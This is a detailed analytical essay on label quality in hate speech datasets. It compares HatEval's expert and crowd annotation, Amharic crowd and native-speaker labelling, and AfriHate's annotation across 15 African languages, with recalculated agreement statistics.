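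The closest substitute comes from *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021), a set of text classification tasks for testing language models that includes HatEval's English hate speech task. Alex and colleagues measured how well a later group of crowd workers reproduced the final labels. The workers scored a macro-averaged F1 of 0.722, while always giving the most common label would score 0.366. Because the two labels are similarly common, 0.722 means the workers matched the final label on somewhat over 70% of the tweets, close to the 75% in the worked example. However, these were not the original workers, and Alex and colleagues count every disagreement with HatEval's label as the worker's error.

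Releasing each annotator's labels can reveal patterns that are lost in a single final label. HS-Brexit, a dataset of 1,120 English tweets about immigration and Brexit, was labeled by three Muslim immigrants in the United Kingdom and a control group of three others. All six agreed on 69% of the tweets. According to *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants saw hate speech and the control group did not. Six people are too few to represent immigrants or any other group. Basile and colleagues describe their experts' language and experience, but don't say whether any were women or immigrants.

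### British and Castilian experts

HatEval's Spanish tweets come from several countries, while its Spanish experts spoke the Castilian variety. One test tweet insults the Argentine politician Victoria Donda. Another calls the singer Demi Lovato a "pelotuda", an insult typical of Argentina and Uruguay, and tells her "cantá" ("sing"), a verb form used there but not in Spain.

*From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages, warns that annotators are more likely to mislabel posts from places other than their own. Its example is the word "fregar", which can have a misogynistic undertone in Spain but not in Ecuador. A Castilian expert could therefore see hate where an Ecuadorian would not, and could also miss a local slur.

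HatEval's vote makes this kind of mistake hard to correct. Some of the Figure Eight workers may have been Latin American, although Basile and colleagues do not say where the workers lived. If so, their vote decided the label only when the two Castilian experts disagreed, and the experts outvoted them when both misunderstood a tweet for lack of local knowledge. Two experts from different countries would have disagreed more often on such tweets, leaving the decision to the crowd.

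It is unknown how often this happened. One tweet in the test data makes a pun on "sudaca" and "sudoku", and its author uses the slur for himself. The final label is correctly "not hateful", so unfamiliarity with the author's dialect did not always lead to error. The organisers replaced Twitter's identification numbers with their own. This protects users, but it prevents other researchers from looking up where those users lived, as Tonneau and colleagues did to trace the origins of posts in other datasets.

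The English tweets have a similar problem. #buildthatwall is a slogan about the border between the United States and Mexico, but the experts spoke British English. British and American English probably differ less than some varieties of Spanish do. Checking for such a mismatch requires knowing the origin of both the posts and the annotators. Tonneau and colleagues found no English dataset that gave both, whereas 66% of the Spanish datasets did, with at least a partial match between the two.

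Besides dialect, the Spanish labels are open to doubt because it can be hard to tell misogyny from a personal insult. The tweet about Lovato, which complains that she talks in the middle of a song, has a final label of hateful. Basile and colleagues interpret "sing and shut your mouth" as covert misogyny, but it could also be plain annoyance with a singer. When Kirk and colleagues checked labels in their sexism dataset, they treated "This woman is just stupid" as wrongly labelled sexist, because it insults one woman without referring to her gender. In HatEval's Spanish test data, 95% of the hateful tweets about women target an individual, so the labels depend heavily on how the annotators separated misogyny from personal insults.

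### Rebalancing after annotation

Only about 10% of the tweets the organisers first annotated contained hate speech. They then selected tweets so that hateful ones made up about 42% of the released data. This gives classifiers more hateful examples to learn from, but it changes what the data can show about reliability.

Cohen's kappa, for example, would rise even if the annotators were no more accurate. Suppose two annotators each label 90% of hateful tweets and 90% of harmless ones correctly, with independent errors. They would agree on 82% of tweets in either version of the data, but their kappa would be 0.39 when 10% of the tweets are hateful and 0.63 when 42% are.

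Selecting tweets by their label can also concentrate labelling errors. If 100 of 1,000 tweets are hateful and a procedure labels 94.5% of each kind correctly, as in the worked example, it labels about 95 of the hateful tweets correctly but also labels about 50 of the 900 harmless ones hateful. About a third of the 144 or so tweets labelled hateful are then mistakes.

If the organisers keep all 144 and add only enough tweets labelled harmless for the 144 to make up 42% of the new dataset, about 15% of its labels are wrong, up from 5.5%. The error rate rises with the same annotators because the selection discards most of the tweets they labelled correctly.

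The real effect is probably smaller. Most harmless tweets are easy to recognise, so experts would probably mislabel fewer than 5.5% of them, and the misogyny tweets from earlier competitions had a different history. The direction of the effect is still a reason to start by checking the tweets labelled hateful in any dataset balanced after annotation.

### The 2019 results

The competition attracted 74 teams. In the main task, detecting hate speech, the best macro-averaged F1 was 0.651 in English and 0.730 in Spanish. The average English system scored 0.448, slightly below the organisers' simple baseline classifier (0.451).

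A second task required systems to get all three labels right for each tweet, and no English system beat a program that called every tweet "not hateful". The other two labels apply only to hateful tweets, so that program was fully correct on the 58% of test tweets that were not hateful. The best team's system was fully correct on 57% of the test tweets. Like Waseem's classifiers, these systems predate current language models.

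The systems' shared errors are more useful than their scores. Basile and colleagues found 569 English tweets that the top three systems had all labelled wrongly. Of these, 507 were false positives, which the systems labelled hateful but the final label marked as not hateful. These false positives made up about 29% of all the tweets with the final label "not hateful" in the English test. In Spanish, 178 of 234 shared errors were false positives.

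So many shared errors in one direction could mean that the annotators had missed hate speech, but the choice of search terms also made these errors likely. The organisers had searched for words such as "bitch", and a classifier that learns to associate the word with hate will also flag harmless uses. One false positive is an affectionate tweet, plainly labelled correctly as not hateful, about a mother who shows off her new shoes and jokingly calls herself a bitch.

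The training and test data also differed. Among hateful English tweets about women, the share that targeted an individual rose from 65% in the training data to 81% in the test data, probably because most of the training tweets came from the earlier competitions. Nozza (2021), one of HatEval's organisers, later found that swear words used as exclamations in harmless posts severely limit classifiers trained on one language and tested on another. Her experiments concerned transfer between languages, but a classifier that relies on swear words can fail within one language for the same reason.

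People have to reread the tweets to tell wrong labels from wrong predictions. Kirk and colleagues reread 100 comments that all of the top ten systems in their sexism competition had misclassified, and judged that the systems were wrong on 76 and the annotators on 24. There is little reason to expect the same proportion in HatEval, since the tweets, definitions and annotators all differed, and most of the system errors they confirmed were missed sexism rather than false alarms. If the proportion did hold, about 137 of the 569 English labels would be wrong, or almost 5% of the test set.

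No full re-annotation or audit of HatEval seems to exist. For *Harmful Language Datasets*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers relabel samples from older datasets, but they left out HatEval because its labels cover only women and immigrants. This narrow scope gave HatEval's annotators a more specific question, but it also made the dataset harder to check against others.

For the datasets they did include, Korre and colleagues tested five definitions, from hate speech to a catch-all category of harmful language, and repeated the annotation five times with different posts. Agreement between annotators was generally low and varied between repetitions. It varied least for the two broadest definitions, "toxic" and the catch-all, though Krippendorff's alpha stayed below 0.5 for both. One new round of crowd labels for HatEval would therefore be a poor test of the old ones.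 An audit would need to use several annotators per tweet who know the relevant dialect, and to publish their individual labels.

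## Amharic labelled by a crowd and by trained native speakers

The main difficulty in labelling Amharic is finding annotators who read it. Amharic is the working language of Ethiopia's federal government and the most widely spoken Semitic language after Arabic, but few of its speakers work on crowd platforms. HatEval's organisers, by contrast, could count on a crowd platform to supply people who read Spanish.

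Between 2022 and 2024, overlapping teams led by Abinew Ali Ayele, mostly from Bahir Dar University in Ethiopia and the University of Hamburg, published three datasets of Amharic tweets. An open crowd labelled the first, and trained native speakers labelled the other two. For all three, annotators chose between "hate" (an attack on a group identity), "offensive" (an insult to a person that does not concern a group), "normal" and a label for tweets they could not judge. The researchers count political affiliation as a group identity, so their "hate" label covers many more targets than HatEval's, which covers only women and immigrants.

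### The Toloka trial

Ayele, Belay and colleagues (2022), in *The 5Js in Ethiopia*, used Toloka, a crowdsourcing platform run by the Russian company Yandex, to label 5,400 Amharic tweets. They chose Toloka because it was cheap, accepted workers in developing countries and could filter them by language or country. The tweets date from the weeks after five violent or contentious events, one each June from 2018 to 2022. The events included the killing of the Oromo singer Hachalu Hundessa and a massacre of ethnic Amhara.

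Three workers labelled each tweet. Workers first practised on 20 tweets and then received tasks of 15, each including one control tweet that the researchers had already labelled. In a first pilot, with 14 workers and 200 tweets, Fleiss' kappa was 0.15. The researchers checked the answers to the control tweets by hand, found workers who had probably relied on Google Translate, and blocked them. In a second pilot, with 29 mostly new workers and 200 more tweets, kappa was 0.25.

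The 579 participants came from 27 countries, including 207 from Ethiopia, 197 from Pakistan and 65 from the United States. Amharic is not a language of Pakistan, so Toloka's language filter probably let in many people who could not read the tweets. The researchers barred 154 workers, more than a quarter of the participants. Kappa for the whole dataset was 0.34.

After the first two of five batches, they also tried admitting only workers in Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates, but nobody started the task in two days. When they reopened it to self-described Amharic speakers everywhere, workers finished it in an hour and a half. A second attempt gave the same result. The lack of response is hard to reconcile with the 207 workers from Ethiopia, some of whom should have started the task within two days. Perhaps most had stopped working by then, or some had listed a false country in their profiles.

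The control tweets were a weak safeguard. In one batch, 85 workers completed an average of 2.54 tasks each, so a typical worker saw only two or three control tweets. Someone guessing among four labels would get two control tweets right one time in sixteen, while a careful native speaker who agrees with the researchers on 80% of tweets would get at least one of the two wrong 36% of the time. Two or three answers are too few to reliably separate guessers from people who see hate speech differently. The researchers could also bar workers only after those workers had submitted some labels, and they do not say whether they discarded those labels.

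Ayele and colleagues credit the bans with raising agreement. That is plausible, but the tweets and most of the workers also changed between the pilots and the main task.

A little guessing is enough to lower kappa this far. If competent workers agreed at 0.48, the figure for the team's next dataset, and everyone else picked labels at random in the same overall proportions, any pair that included a guesser would have an expected kappa of zero. The overall kappa would then be 0.48 times the square of the share of labels from competent workers. It would be 0.34 if 16% of the labels were guesses and 0.15 if 44% were. At 16%, guessers would cast at least two of the three votes on about 7% of tweets.

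However, workers who use Google Translate all read much the same translation and can make the same mistakes, so they agree more often than workers who guess at random. The share of unqualified workers could therefore have been well above 16%, and the rise in agreement from 0.15 to 0.34 does not prove that the remaining workers knew Amharic.

### Mistakes the crowd agreed on

Some of the published errors fit this explanation. One tweet says there will be no peace until the "musketeers" are gone from Oromia and Ethiopia, and all three workers labelled it "normal". The Amharic word translated as "musketeers" is on the researchers' list of hate keywords, and they say the tweet attacks an ethnic group, but in English translation it seems to be about soldiers. All three workers also labelled "Stop genocide targeting the Amharas!!" as "hate", although it condemns violence. A worker who reacts to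 the word "genocide" without following the sentence would make this mistake, but so would a native speaker in a hurry.

The workers had similar trouble with idioms. One tweet that all three workers labelled as hate accuses someone of fearing the donkey and dealing with what it carries, an idiom for avoiding the real problem.

For 801 tweets, the three workers chose three different labels, so the researchers asked a fourth. For 134 of these tweets, the fourth worker chose the one remaining label, and the researchers dropped them. The other 667, about an eighth of the final dataset, have a label that only two of four workers chose.

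One of the tweets with four different labels is a plain news item about a politician's election as chair of her party. It leaves little room for reasonable disagreement, unlike an insult or a sarcastic remark. This suggests that at least some of the low agreement came from workers who did not understand or did not read the tweets, although a few published examples cannot show how common this was.

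In 2022, the researchers thought a kappa of 0.34 looked good for crowdsourcing, compared with 0.15 to 0.26 for older datasets in four languages. Ayele, Belay and colleagues acknowledge in *Challenges of Amharic Hate Speech Data Annotation Using Yandex Toloka Crowdsourcing Platform* that Toloka funded the work. A year later, several of the same researchers called the dataset "low-quality" and blamed the decision to use crowdsourcing for a language with so few online workers.

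### Two native speakers and an adjudicator

For the next dataset, described in *Exploring Amharic Hate Speech Data Collection and Classification Approaches*, Ayele, Yimam and colleagues (2023) recruited native speakers directly. Two of them independently labelled each of about 15,100 tweets, and a third set the final label. The tweets date from October 2020 to November 2021, when war broke out in the Tigray region and Ethiopia held a national election.

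The researchers selected all 3,013 pilot tweets for containing hateful or offensive keywords, many of which volunteers had suggested through online forms. About half of them were hateful. To balance the main dataset, the researchers took 30% of each batch from tweets without any of the keywords. Cohen's kappa was 0.44 in the pilot and 0.48 in the main task.

The annotators received intensive training and a manual, and the researchers checked each of the 22 main batches before starting the next. Each annotator labelled between 3,800 and 4,500 tweets. The researchers do not give the total number of annotators, but at that rate there would have been seven or eight for the two independent labels, or up to twelve if the adjudicators' work is included. The researchers chose people of different ages, genders, religions and cultural backgrounds, yet list a lack of diversity among the dataset's limitations.

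The adjudicator could overrule both annotators even when they agreed. In one tweet, a user explained that the word "medede" means a crazy, disrespectful person who talks at random. Both annotators marked the tweet as offensive, probably because it mentions another user. The adjudicator saw a definition rather than an insult and marked it as normal. HatEval's majority vote could not have overruled two experts who agreed. The drawback of adjudication is that the final label can rest on one person's reading, and the researchers do not report how often that happened.

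They also brought in a lawyer, a political scientist and a journalism scholar, who discussed why the annotators and the adjudicator had disagreed in the pilot. These three were experts in subjects related to hate speech, but the native speakers did the labelling.

Three experts later checked some of the labels for correctness, which is rarely done. The researchers had trained a classifier on the dataset, and its predictions differed from the final labels on 467 of 1,501 test tweets. The experts reviewed a random quarter of those 467. The published percentages fit a sample of 118 tweets, in which the classifier was wrong on 75, the annotators were wrong on 34 and nine had no clear answer.

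If that sample is typical, about 135 of the 1,501 test labels (9%) are wrong. The true figure is probably higher, because the experts did not check tweets where the classifier agreed with the label. The labels still needed an audit, even after training and adjudication. No one has checked the Toloka labels in a comparable way, so it is unknown how much worse they are.

### Five labels per tweet

In *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech*, Ayele, Jalew and colleagues (2024) collected a wider range of labels for 8,300 tweets, mostly from 2022. Five annotators per tweet chose a category, named the target of any hate and rated how hateful or offensive the tweet was from 1 to 5. Fleiss' kappa for the category was 0.49.

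The pool consisted of 11 native speakers, five women and six men, with varied ethnic and religious backgrounds. They came from different parts of Ethiopia, but all had a master's degree or were studying for one. Before starting, they had practical training, labelled a test sample individually and discussed the results as a group. Ayele (2024), in *Hate Speech Detection and Analysis for Low-Resource Languages*, a doctoral dissertation defended in April 2025, calls them experts. The dissertation describes their native language, university education and training for the task, but no earlier work on hate speech.

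Each tweet's final label was the category with the most votes. When two categories tied with two votes each, hate took priority over the others, and offensive over normal. A tweet that two people called hateful, two normal and one offensive was therefore labelled hate, although three of the five annotators had chosen another category.

### Agreement on the category and the target

All five annotators chose the same category for 39% of the tweets. They agreed on the target far less often.

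| Final label | Tweets | All five agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 4,149 | 38% |
| Offensive | 2,164 | 31% |
| Normal | 1,945 | 49% |
| Ethnic target | 2,357 | 14% |
| Political target | 3,249 | 15% |
| Religious target | 359 | 15% |
| Gender target | 42 | 0% |

Much of the drop in agreement on targets comes from the way the researchers counted, rather than from disagreement about whom the hateful tweets attack. They assigned a target to 6,040 tweets, although only 4,149 had "hate" as their final category. Apparently, a tweet could receive a target even if most annotators did not think it was hateful. Annotators named targets only for tweets they had labelled "hate", so all five could agree on a target only if all five had chosen that label. They did so for 1,575 tweets, so unanimous agreement on the target could not have exceeded 26% of the 6,040, even if annotators had never disagreed about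 whom a tweet attacked.

All five annotators named the same target for 867 (55%) of those 1,575 tweets. If each annotator independently chose the usual target with the same probability, that probability would have to be about 89% to produce 55% unanimity. The same calculation gives about 82% for the 38% unanimity on hate. By this measure, the annotators were at least as consistent about the target as about the category. The comparison somewhat favours the target question, because tweets that everyone considers hateful are probably clearer than the rest.

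Group size affects unanimity here, as it affected split votes among crowd workers. If each person has an 82% chance of labelling a hateful tweet "hate", three people would all do so for about 56% of such tweets, so the 39% cannot be compared directly with the rate of unanimity in pools of three.

Some of the disagreement about targets was real, but the label set probably caused part of it. For 3,290 tweets, the annotators' choices included both ethnicity and politics. Most Ethiopian parties have an ethnic base, so an attack on a party's supporters can be both political and ethnic. One annotator may choose "ethnic" and another "political" even though they understand the tweet in the same way. A combined label, like the "both" that Waseem added for racism and sexism, would have separated these cases from genuine disagreement.

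The wider scope also seems less useful in practice, because adding targets to the annotation form does not ensure that the dataset has enough examples of them. Only 42 tweets have gender as their target, and 33 have a target in the "other" group, which includes disability. The annotators were not unanimous on any of these tweets. An overall kappa would be of almost no use for judging agreement on such rare labels.

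The intensity scores also need care, because they don't distinguish a tweet that every annotator finds mildly hateful from one that only some find hateful but rate as severe. Ayele and colleagues averaged the ratings over all five annotators, counting a zero for anyone who had not chosen the category in question. A tweet therefore scores 2 if all five call it hateful and rate it 2, or if only two call it hateful and both rate it 5.

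The average score was 2.48 for tweets labelled hateful and 3.56 for those on which all five annotators agreed. The researchers take the spread of scores as evidence that hatefulness is a matter of degree. That may well be true, but part of the spread reflects how many annotators saw any hate in a tweet. Averaging only the ratings of those who did, and reporting how many there were, would separate severity from disagreement.

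### Pay, training and numbers

The Toloka workers earned $0.10 for 15 tweets, or about $0.007 per tweet. The native speakers earned $0.01 per tweet in 2023 and $0.03 in 2024. The $0.03 was paid to each annotator rather than split among five. Ayele reports that an annotator labelled about 100 tweets an hour and earned about 180 birr, or about $3 at $0.03 per tweet.

| | Toloka trial | 2023 dataset | 2024 dataset |
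|---|---|---|---|
| People | 579 | about 7 to 12 | 11 |
| Labels per tweet | 3 | 2, then an adjudicator | 5 |
| Preparation | 20 practice tweets | manual and intensive training | training, test and group review |
| Pay per tweet | $0.007 | $0.01 | $0.03 |
| Time per tweet | 21 seconds | 24 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Pay per hour | about $1.16 | $1.50 | about $3 |
| Category kappa | 0.34 (Fleiss) | 0.48 (Cohen) | 0.49 (Fleiss) |

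The Toloka time, which comes from a single batch, suggests that the average worker took nearly as long as a trained annotator and that haste alone does not explain the low agreement. But the average could combine many workers who clicked at random with a few who took breaks, and workers may also have spent time translating tweets.

Trained annotators cost only about 50% more than the crowd. Three crowd labels cost about $0.02 per tweet, while two native speakers and an adjudicator cost about $0.03 if all three earned the same rate. The difference was small because paying a cent per tweet already matched the hourly wage of a graduate with a bachelor's degree in Ethiopia. In the budget example for Waseem's proposal, by contrast, an expert label cost twenty times as much as a crowd label.

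These figures exclude the cost of writing manuals, training people and checking batches. The crowd's clear advantage was speed. Workers could finish a batch of 1,000 tweets in an hour and a half, whereas annotation for the 2023 dataset took more than a year.

The $0.03 paid in 2024 also covered more work, since annotators answered up to three questions per tweet. Even so, hourly pay doubled and preparation became more thorough, while kappa rose only from 0.48 to 0.49. Adding annotators per tweet does not by itself raise kappa, because kappa measures agreement between individuals, not the stability of their combined vote. A kappa of about 0.5 may be the most that trained native speakers can reach with these categories on tweets this contentious, but two datasets are too few to establish that.

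The crowd was by far the largest pool, but its size is weak evidence of a wide range of viewpoints, because a label from a worker who cannot read the tweet does not reflect an opinion about it. Eleven native speakers from different ethnic and religious groups probably represent Ethiopian opinion better than several hundred unverified workers, although a pool of people with postgraduate education still leaves out most of the country.

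### Limits of the comparison

The gap between 0.34 and 0.48 cannot be attributed to native speakers alone, because the three datasets differ in more than their annotators. The tweets come from different periods and the researchers selected them in different ways, with the Toloka tweets concentrated around outbreaks of violence. The 2024 annotators also had to consider targets and intensity. The crowd and the 2023 pool worked from the same written guideline, according to Ayele, but their training, supervision and pay differed.

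The difference between Fleiss' and Cohen's kappa matters least. If individual annotators used each label about as often as it appears in the final data, chance agreement was between 35% and 38% in all three datasets, and observed agreement was about 57% for the crowd and 68% for both native-speaker pools. *AfriHate* reports 0.63 for Amharic, but this is a free-marginal kappa and would need to be converted before it could be compared with the others.

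Ayele concludes that in-house annotation gives higher agreement than crowdsourcing, but he relies on the same two figures, 0.34 and 0.48, which come from different sets of tweets. The team had planned in 2022 to compare the two methods experimentally. For a small test, two native speakers could relabel 500 of the Toloka tweets for $10 at the 2023 rate, not counting training. Their labels would show how well they agree on those tweets and how often the crowd's final label was wrong.

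The classifiers' scores are weak evidence about the annotators. The best F1 scores were 0.50 on the Toloka labels, 0.72 on the 2023 labels and 0.75 on the 2024 category labels. But the researchers tested each classifier on labels from its own dataset, as with Waseem's classifiers, and the Toloka set had only about a third as many training tweets as the 2023 set.

### A shortage of speakers

The failed country filter is the strongest sign that the Amharic trial lacked qualified workers. Crowdsourcing can do better where suitable workers are available. HateXplain's English-language crowd reached a kappa of 0.46, close to that of the Amharic native speakers, and Röttger and colleagues' British crowd workers reached higher agreement with detailed guidelines.

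A supply of speakers is not enough to ensure high agreement, however. *Multilingual Racial Hate Speech Detection Using Transfer Learning* (Ayele, Dinter and colleagues, 2023) also studied French tweets written after the killing of George Floyd. The workers again came from Toloka, but they had to pass a French test and live in France or Belgium, and 265 of the 275 were in France. Three workers labelled each of about 5,000 tweets, and Fleiss' kappa was only 0.30, slightly below the Amharic crowd's 0.34.

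The French workers received the same $0.10 per task, which is far less attractive in France than in Ethiopia. They spent an average of 2 minutes and 10 seconds on 15 tweets, less than nine seconds per tweet. Workers who pass a language test may still not read the tweets carefully. This comparison is also uncontrolled, because the tweets were in French and the task included an extra question about racism, so low pay is only one possible explanation.

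The researchers could not reliably reach Amharic speakers through Toloka, but they could by recruiting directly in Ethiopia, at nearly the same price per tweet. Screening could have improved the crowd's labels only if enough Amharic speakers had been on the platform to pass it. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether crowd workers in general are good annotators.

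## AfriHate: native speakers in 15 African languages

For *AfriHate*, native speakers labelled 90,437 tweets in 15 languages as hateful, abusive or neutral. The languages are Algerian and Moroccan Arabic, Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Nigerian Pidgin, Oromo, Somali, Swahili, Tigrinya, Twi, Xhosa, Yorùbá and Zulu. The researchers ruled out crowd platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific because annotators for African languages are not available there. Several of the researchers had also run the Toloka trial, in which many workers probably could not read Amharic.

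*AfriHate* also cites Kirk and colleagues for the view that trained annotators produce better labels. But it contains no crowd labels, so it cannot show how much better its native speakers did than crowd workers would have.

### Finding the tweets

For 13 of the 15 languages, Twitter's search tool could not filter by language, so the researchers searched for keywords, hashtags, common words, user names and locations. They collected tweets from 2012 to 2023. To build the keyword lists, native speakers first listed hateful, abusive and controversial words. Social media influencers then asked their followers to add more through an anonymous form. The researchers also took words from two existing lists of hate terms, and native speakers reviewed the resulting terms before the search began.

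The project therefore did use a crowd, but to suggest vocabulary. A bad suggestion does little harm, since a native speaker can delete it. The lists ranged from 36 words for Swahili to 626 for Kinyarwanda.

Some languages needed other sources. Native speakers gathered all the Kinyarwanda and Twi tweets by hand, partly from the accounts of public figures who often post abuse. For Swahili, which makes up 23% of *AfriHate*, annotators relabelled tweets from three older datasets, on sentiment, misinformation and hate speech.

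The researchers next had to identify the language of each tweet. The same keyword can exist in several languages, people mix languages within a tweet, and some languages have more than one script. Existing software often misidentified the language, so the researchers trained their own identifier on text in 511 languages and then on African tweets. Annotators could also mark tweets as being in another language, and the researchers removed those.

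Nigerian Pidgin is not always clearly distinct from English. The tweet that *AfriHate* gives as its example of Pidgin is identical to its English translation. This may not be an error, since the two languages share much of their vocabulary, but an annotator could read the tweet without knowing any Pidgin.

### "Aboki" and the first pass

In a pilot, annotators labelled most of the Hausa tweets neutral, although the researchers had collected them by searching for hateful and abusive words. One reason was that some keywords mean different things in different regions. "Aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. A keyword search returns both uses, and an annotator who knows only one will mislabel the other.

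The example also shows that speaking a language natively may not be enough. In Nigeria, Hausa is spoken mainly in the north. A Hausa speaker will know the word's friendly meaning, but needs some familiarity with how southerners use it to recognise the insult. HatEval's Castilian experts faced a similar difficulty with Latin American Spanish. *AfriHate* does not report which regions its three Hausa annotators came from.

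To get enough hateful and abusive tweets, the researchers added a pre-annotation step in eight languages: Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Moroccan Arabic, Nigerian Pidgin, Twi, Xhosa and Zulu. They gave annotators a pool of tweets and asked them to pick those likely to be hateful or abusive. Several annotators then labelled the selected tweets.

This step saves a lot of work when most tweets are harmless, but the selection depends on what the first reader notices. If that reader recognises 80% of the hateful tweets, the remaining 20% never reach the other annotators, and voting cannot recover them. Kappa does not measure this loss, because the missing tweets have no labels to compare.

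The first pass was also far from final. Across the eight languages, 41% of the tweets in the published data are labelled "neutral". Either the first readers selected many tweets that the group later found harmless, or the researchers added neutral tweets without mentioning it.

### Annotators and labels

The researchers trained native speakers of each language as annotators and appointed another native speaker as "language lead" to control quality. Each language had between three and eleven annotators, for a total of 78 if nobody worked on two languages. Three or four annotators labelled each tweet, and the label with the most votes became the gold label.

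The guidelines define hate as language that expresses hatred towards a group or person because of ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation or another characteristic. Hate also includes threats of violence. Abusive language is rude, insulting or belittling and aims to offend an individual. A neutral tweet contains no "bad language" of either kind.

This last definition could mislead annotators, because a tweet can attack a group in polite words, as the Maltese comment about having no room for "these people" did. The annotators seem to have looked beyond the wording at least sometimes. The writer of one Tigrinya tweet asks whether Tigrayans have nobody like Bismarck, who unified Germany. The tweet is labelled "hate" with an ethnic target, although it contains no insulting word.

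Other cases are harder to classify. The Nigerian Pidgin example mocks somebody over Biafra, the region that tried to secede from Nigeria, and ends with "Senseless fool". Its label is "abusive", which treats it as a personal insult. A reader who saw it as an attack on Biafra's supporters as a group could reasonably have chosen "hate".

Annotators also named one or more targets for each hateful tweet: ethnicity, politics, gender, disability, religion or other. "Other" includes racism and sexual orientation, so users of the data cannot separate attacks on gay people from attacks on people of another race. The researchers did not collect targets for abusive tweets because much abuse is generic or aimed at one person. In some languages, including Hausa, annotators also marked the words that led them to their label.

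AfriHate's labels cover a much wider range of targets than HatEval's. In five languages (Amharic, Kinyarwanda, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya), the most common target is politics, which HatEval's labels do not cover.

### How many tweets each label has

The next table gives the label counts, ordered by the number of hateful tweets. The table in *AfriHate* swaps the Algerian and Moroccan headings. The released data contain about 1,250 Algerian tweets and 4,630 Moroccan ones, which shows the correct heading for each column.

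| Language | Tweets | Hateful tweets | Hate | Abusive | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 21,092 | 3,974 | 19% | 37% | 45% |
| Tigrinya | 5,072 | 2,940 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Oromo | 5,032 | 2,293 | 46% | 13% | 41% |
| Amharic | 4,958 | 2,246 | 45% | 27% | 27% |
| Kinyarwanda | 4,722 | 1,268 | 27% | 24% | 49% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 10,599 | 1,177 | 11% | 49% | 39% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 4,634 | 674 | 15% | 49% | 36% |
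| Twi | 3,901 | 443 | 11% | 84% | 5% |
| Somali | 4,660 | 388 | 8% | 30% | 62% |
| Hausa | 6,644 | 343 | 5% | 35% | 60% |
| Igbo | 5,003 | 251 | 5% | 70% | 25% |
| Xhosa | 3,683 | 210 | 6% | 42% | 52% |
| Algerian Arabic | 1,250 | 162 | 13% | 62% | 25% |
| Yorùbá | 4,879 | 150 | 3% | 54% | 43% |
| Zulu | 4,308 | 147 | 3% | 43% | 54% |

Four languages (Swahili, Tigrinya, Oromo and Amharic) supply 69% of the hateful tweets. The seven languages with the fewest, from Somali to Zulu, together supply about 10%. For these seven, *AfriHate* is mainly a dataset of abusive language.

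The shares do not measure how common hate is in each language, because the keywords, the hand-picked accounts and the first pass all affect them. Estimating that would take a random sample of tweets.

The data on targets is even sparser. Of the 90 combinations of six targets and 15 languages, 22 have no tweets and another 22 have fewer than 20. Eight languages have no tweets with disability as a target, and Swahili has 112 of the 182 such tweets in the collection.

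Even these counts need caution, because they do not match the number of hateful tweets. Igbo has 251 hateful tweets but 383 with an ethnic target. Letting annotators name several targets per tweet cannot explain this, because a single target outnumbers the hateful tweets. The researchers apparently counted targets for some tweets whose gold label is not "hate", as happened in the 2024 Amharic dataset. Hausa has 343 hateful tweets but only 72 targets. The table of targets also lists no Xhosa tweets that target religion, although the paper's example of Xhosa hate does.

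Every AfriHate test set contains at least 100 tweets with each label. Yorùbá has only 150 hateful tweets, so at most 50 remained for training and tuning. A classifier trained on the Yorùbá data scored an F1 of 0.07 on the "hate" label, while GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, reached 0.53 after seeing 20 examples. The trained classifier's low score probably reflects the lack of examples, since the labels were consistent enough for GPT-4o to match some of them.

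Zulu had at most 47 hateful tweets for training, yet the same kind of classifier scored 0.69. Nearly all the targets recorded for Zulu are ethnic, whereas those for Yorùbá are spread over all six types. A classifier may learn more from 47 examples of one kind of hate than from 50 examples of six kinds, though other differences between the datasets could also be responsible.

Users of the data can merge labels to get larger classes, but they lose the distinctions the annotators made. *Hausa Hate Speech Detection* (Sulaiman and Ahmad, 2026) combines the hateful and abusive Hausa tweets into a single "hate" class. *AfriHate*'s annotators labelled 87% of the tweets in that class as abusive rather than hateful, so a classifier trained on it mainly learns to detect insults.

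Merging labels also changes the agreement figure. The Hausa annotators' free-marginal kappa of 0.75 with three labels means that they agreed about 83% of the time. With two labels, the same 83% gives a kappa of only 0.67. Merging cannot lower observed agreement, so 0.67 is the minimum kappa for the merged labels, but the 0.75 does not apply to them.

### Agreement by language

*AfriHate* reports a free-marginal kappa for each language, ranging from 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and Zulu. Since free-marginal kappa doesn't account for how often annotators used each label, the next table adds a fixed-marginal estimate for each language. This estimate uses observed agreement, recovered from the published kappa, and chance agreement, calculated from the gold-label shares. The last column gives the Cohen's kappas that *Beyond Majority Voting* reports for 12 of the languages.

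| Language | People in the pool | Free-marginal kappa | Fixed-marginal estimate | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With pre-annotation** | | | | |
| Kinyarwanda | 3 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Zulu | 3 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Igbo | 6 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Hausa | 3 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Twi | 3 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 3 | 0.65 | 0.60 | – |
| Xhosa | 3 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
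| Moroccan Arabic | 3 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| **Without pre-annotation** | | | | |
| Algerian Arabic | 7 | 0.68 | 0.60 | – |
| Yorùbá | 4 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Amharic | 11 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Oromo | 9 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Swahili | 5 | 0.55 | 0.53 | – |
| Somali | 7 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Tigrinya | 8 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

Kappa changes most for Twi. Its free-marginal kappa of 0.75 assumes a chance agreement of one third, so the annotators must have agreed on about 83% of their pairs of labels (0.333 + 0.75 × 0.667). But 84% of the Twi tweets have the label "abusive", 11% "hate" and 5% "neutral". Annotators who chose labels at random in these proportions would agree about 72% of the time (0.84² + 0.11² + 0.05²). Fixed-marginal kappa is then (0.83 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or about 0.40 when calculated from the unrounded values.

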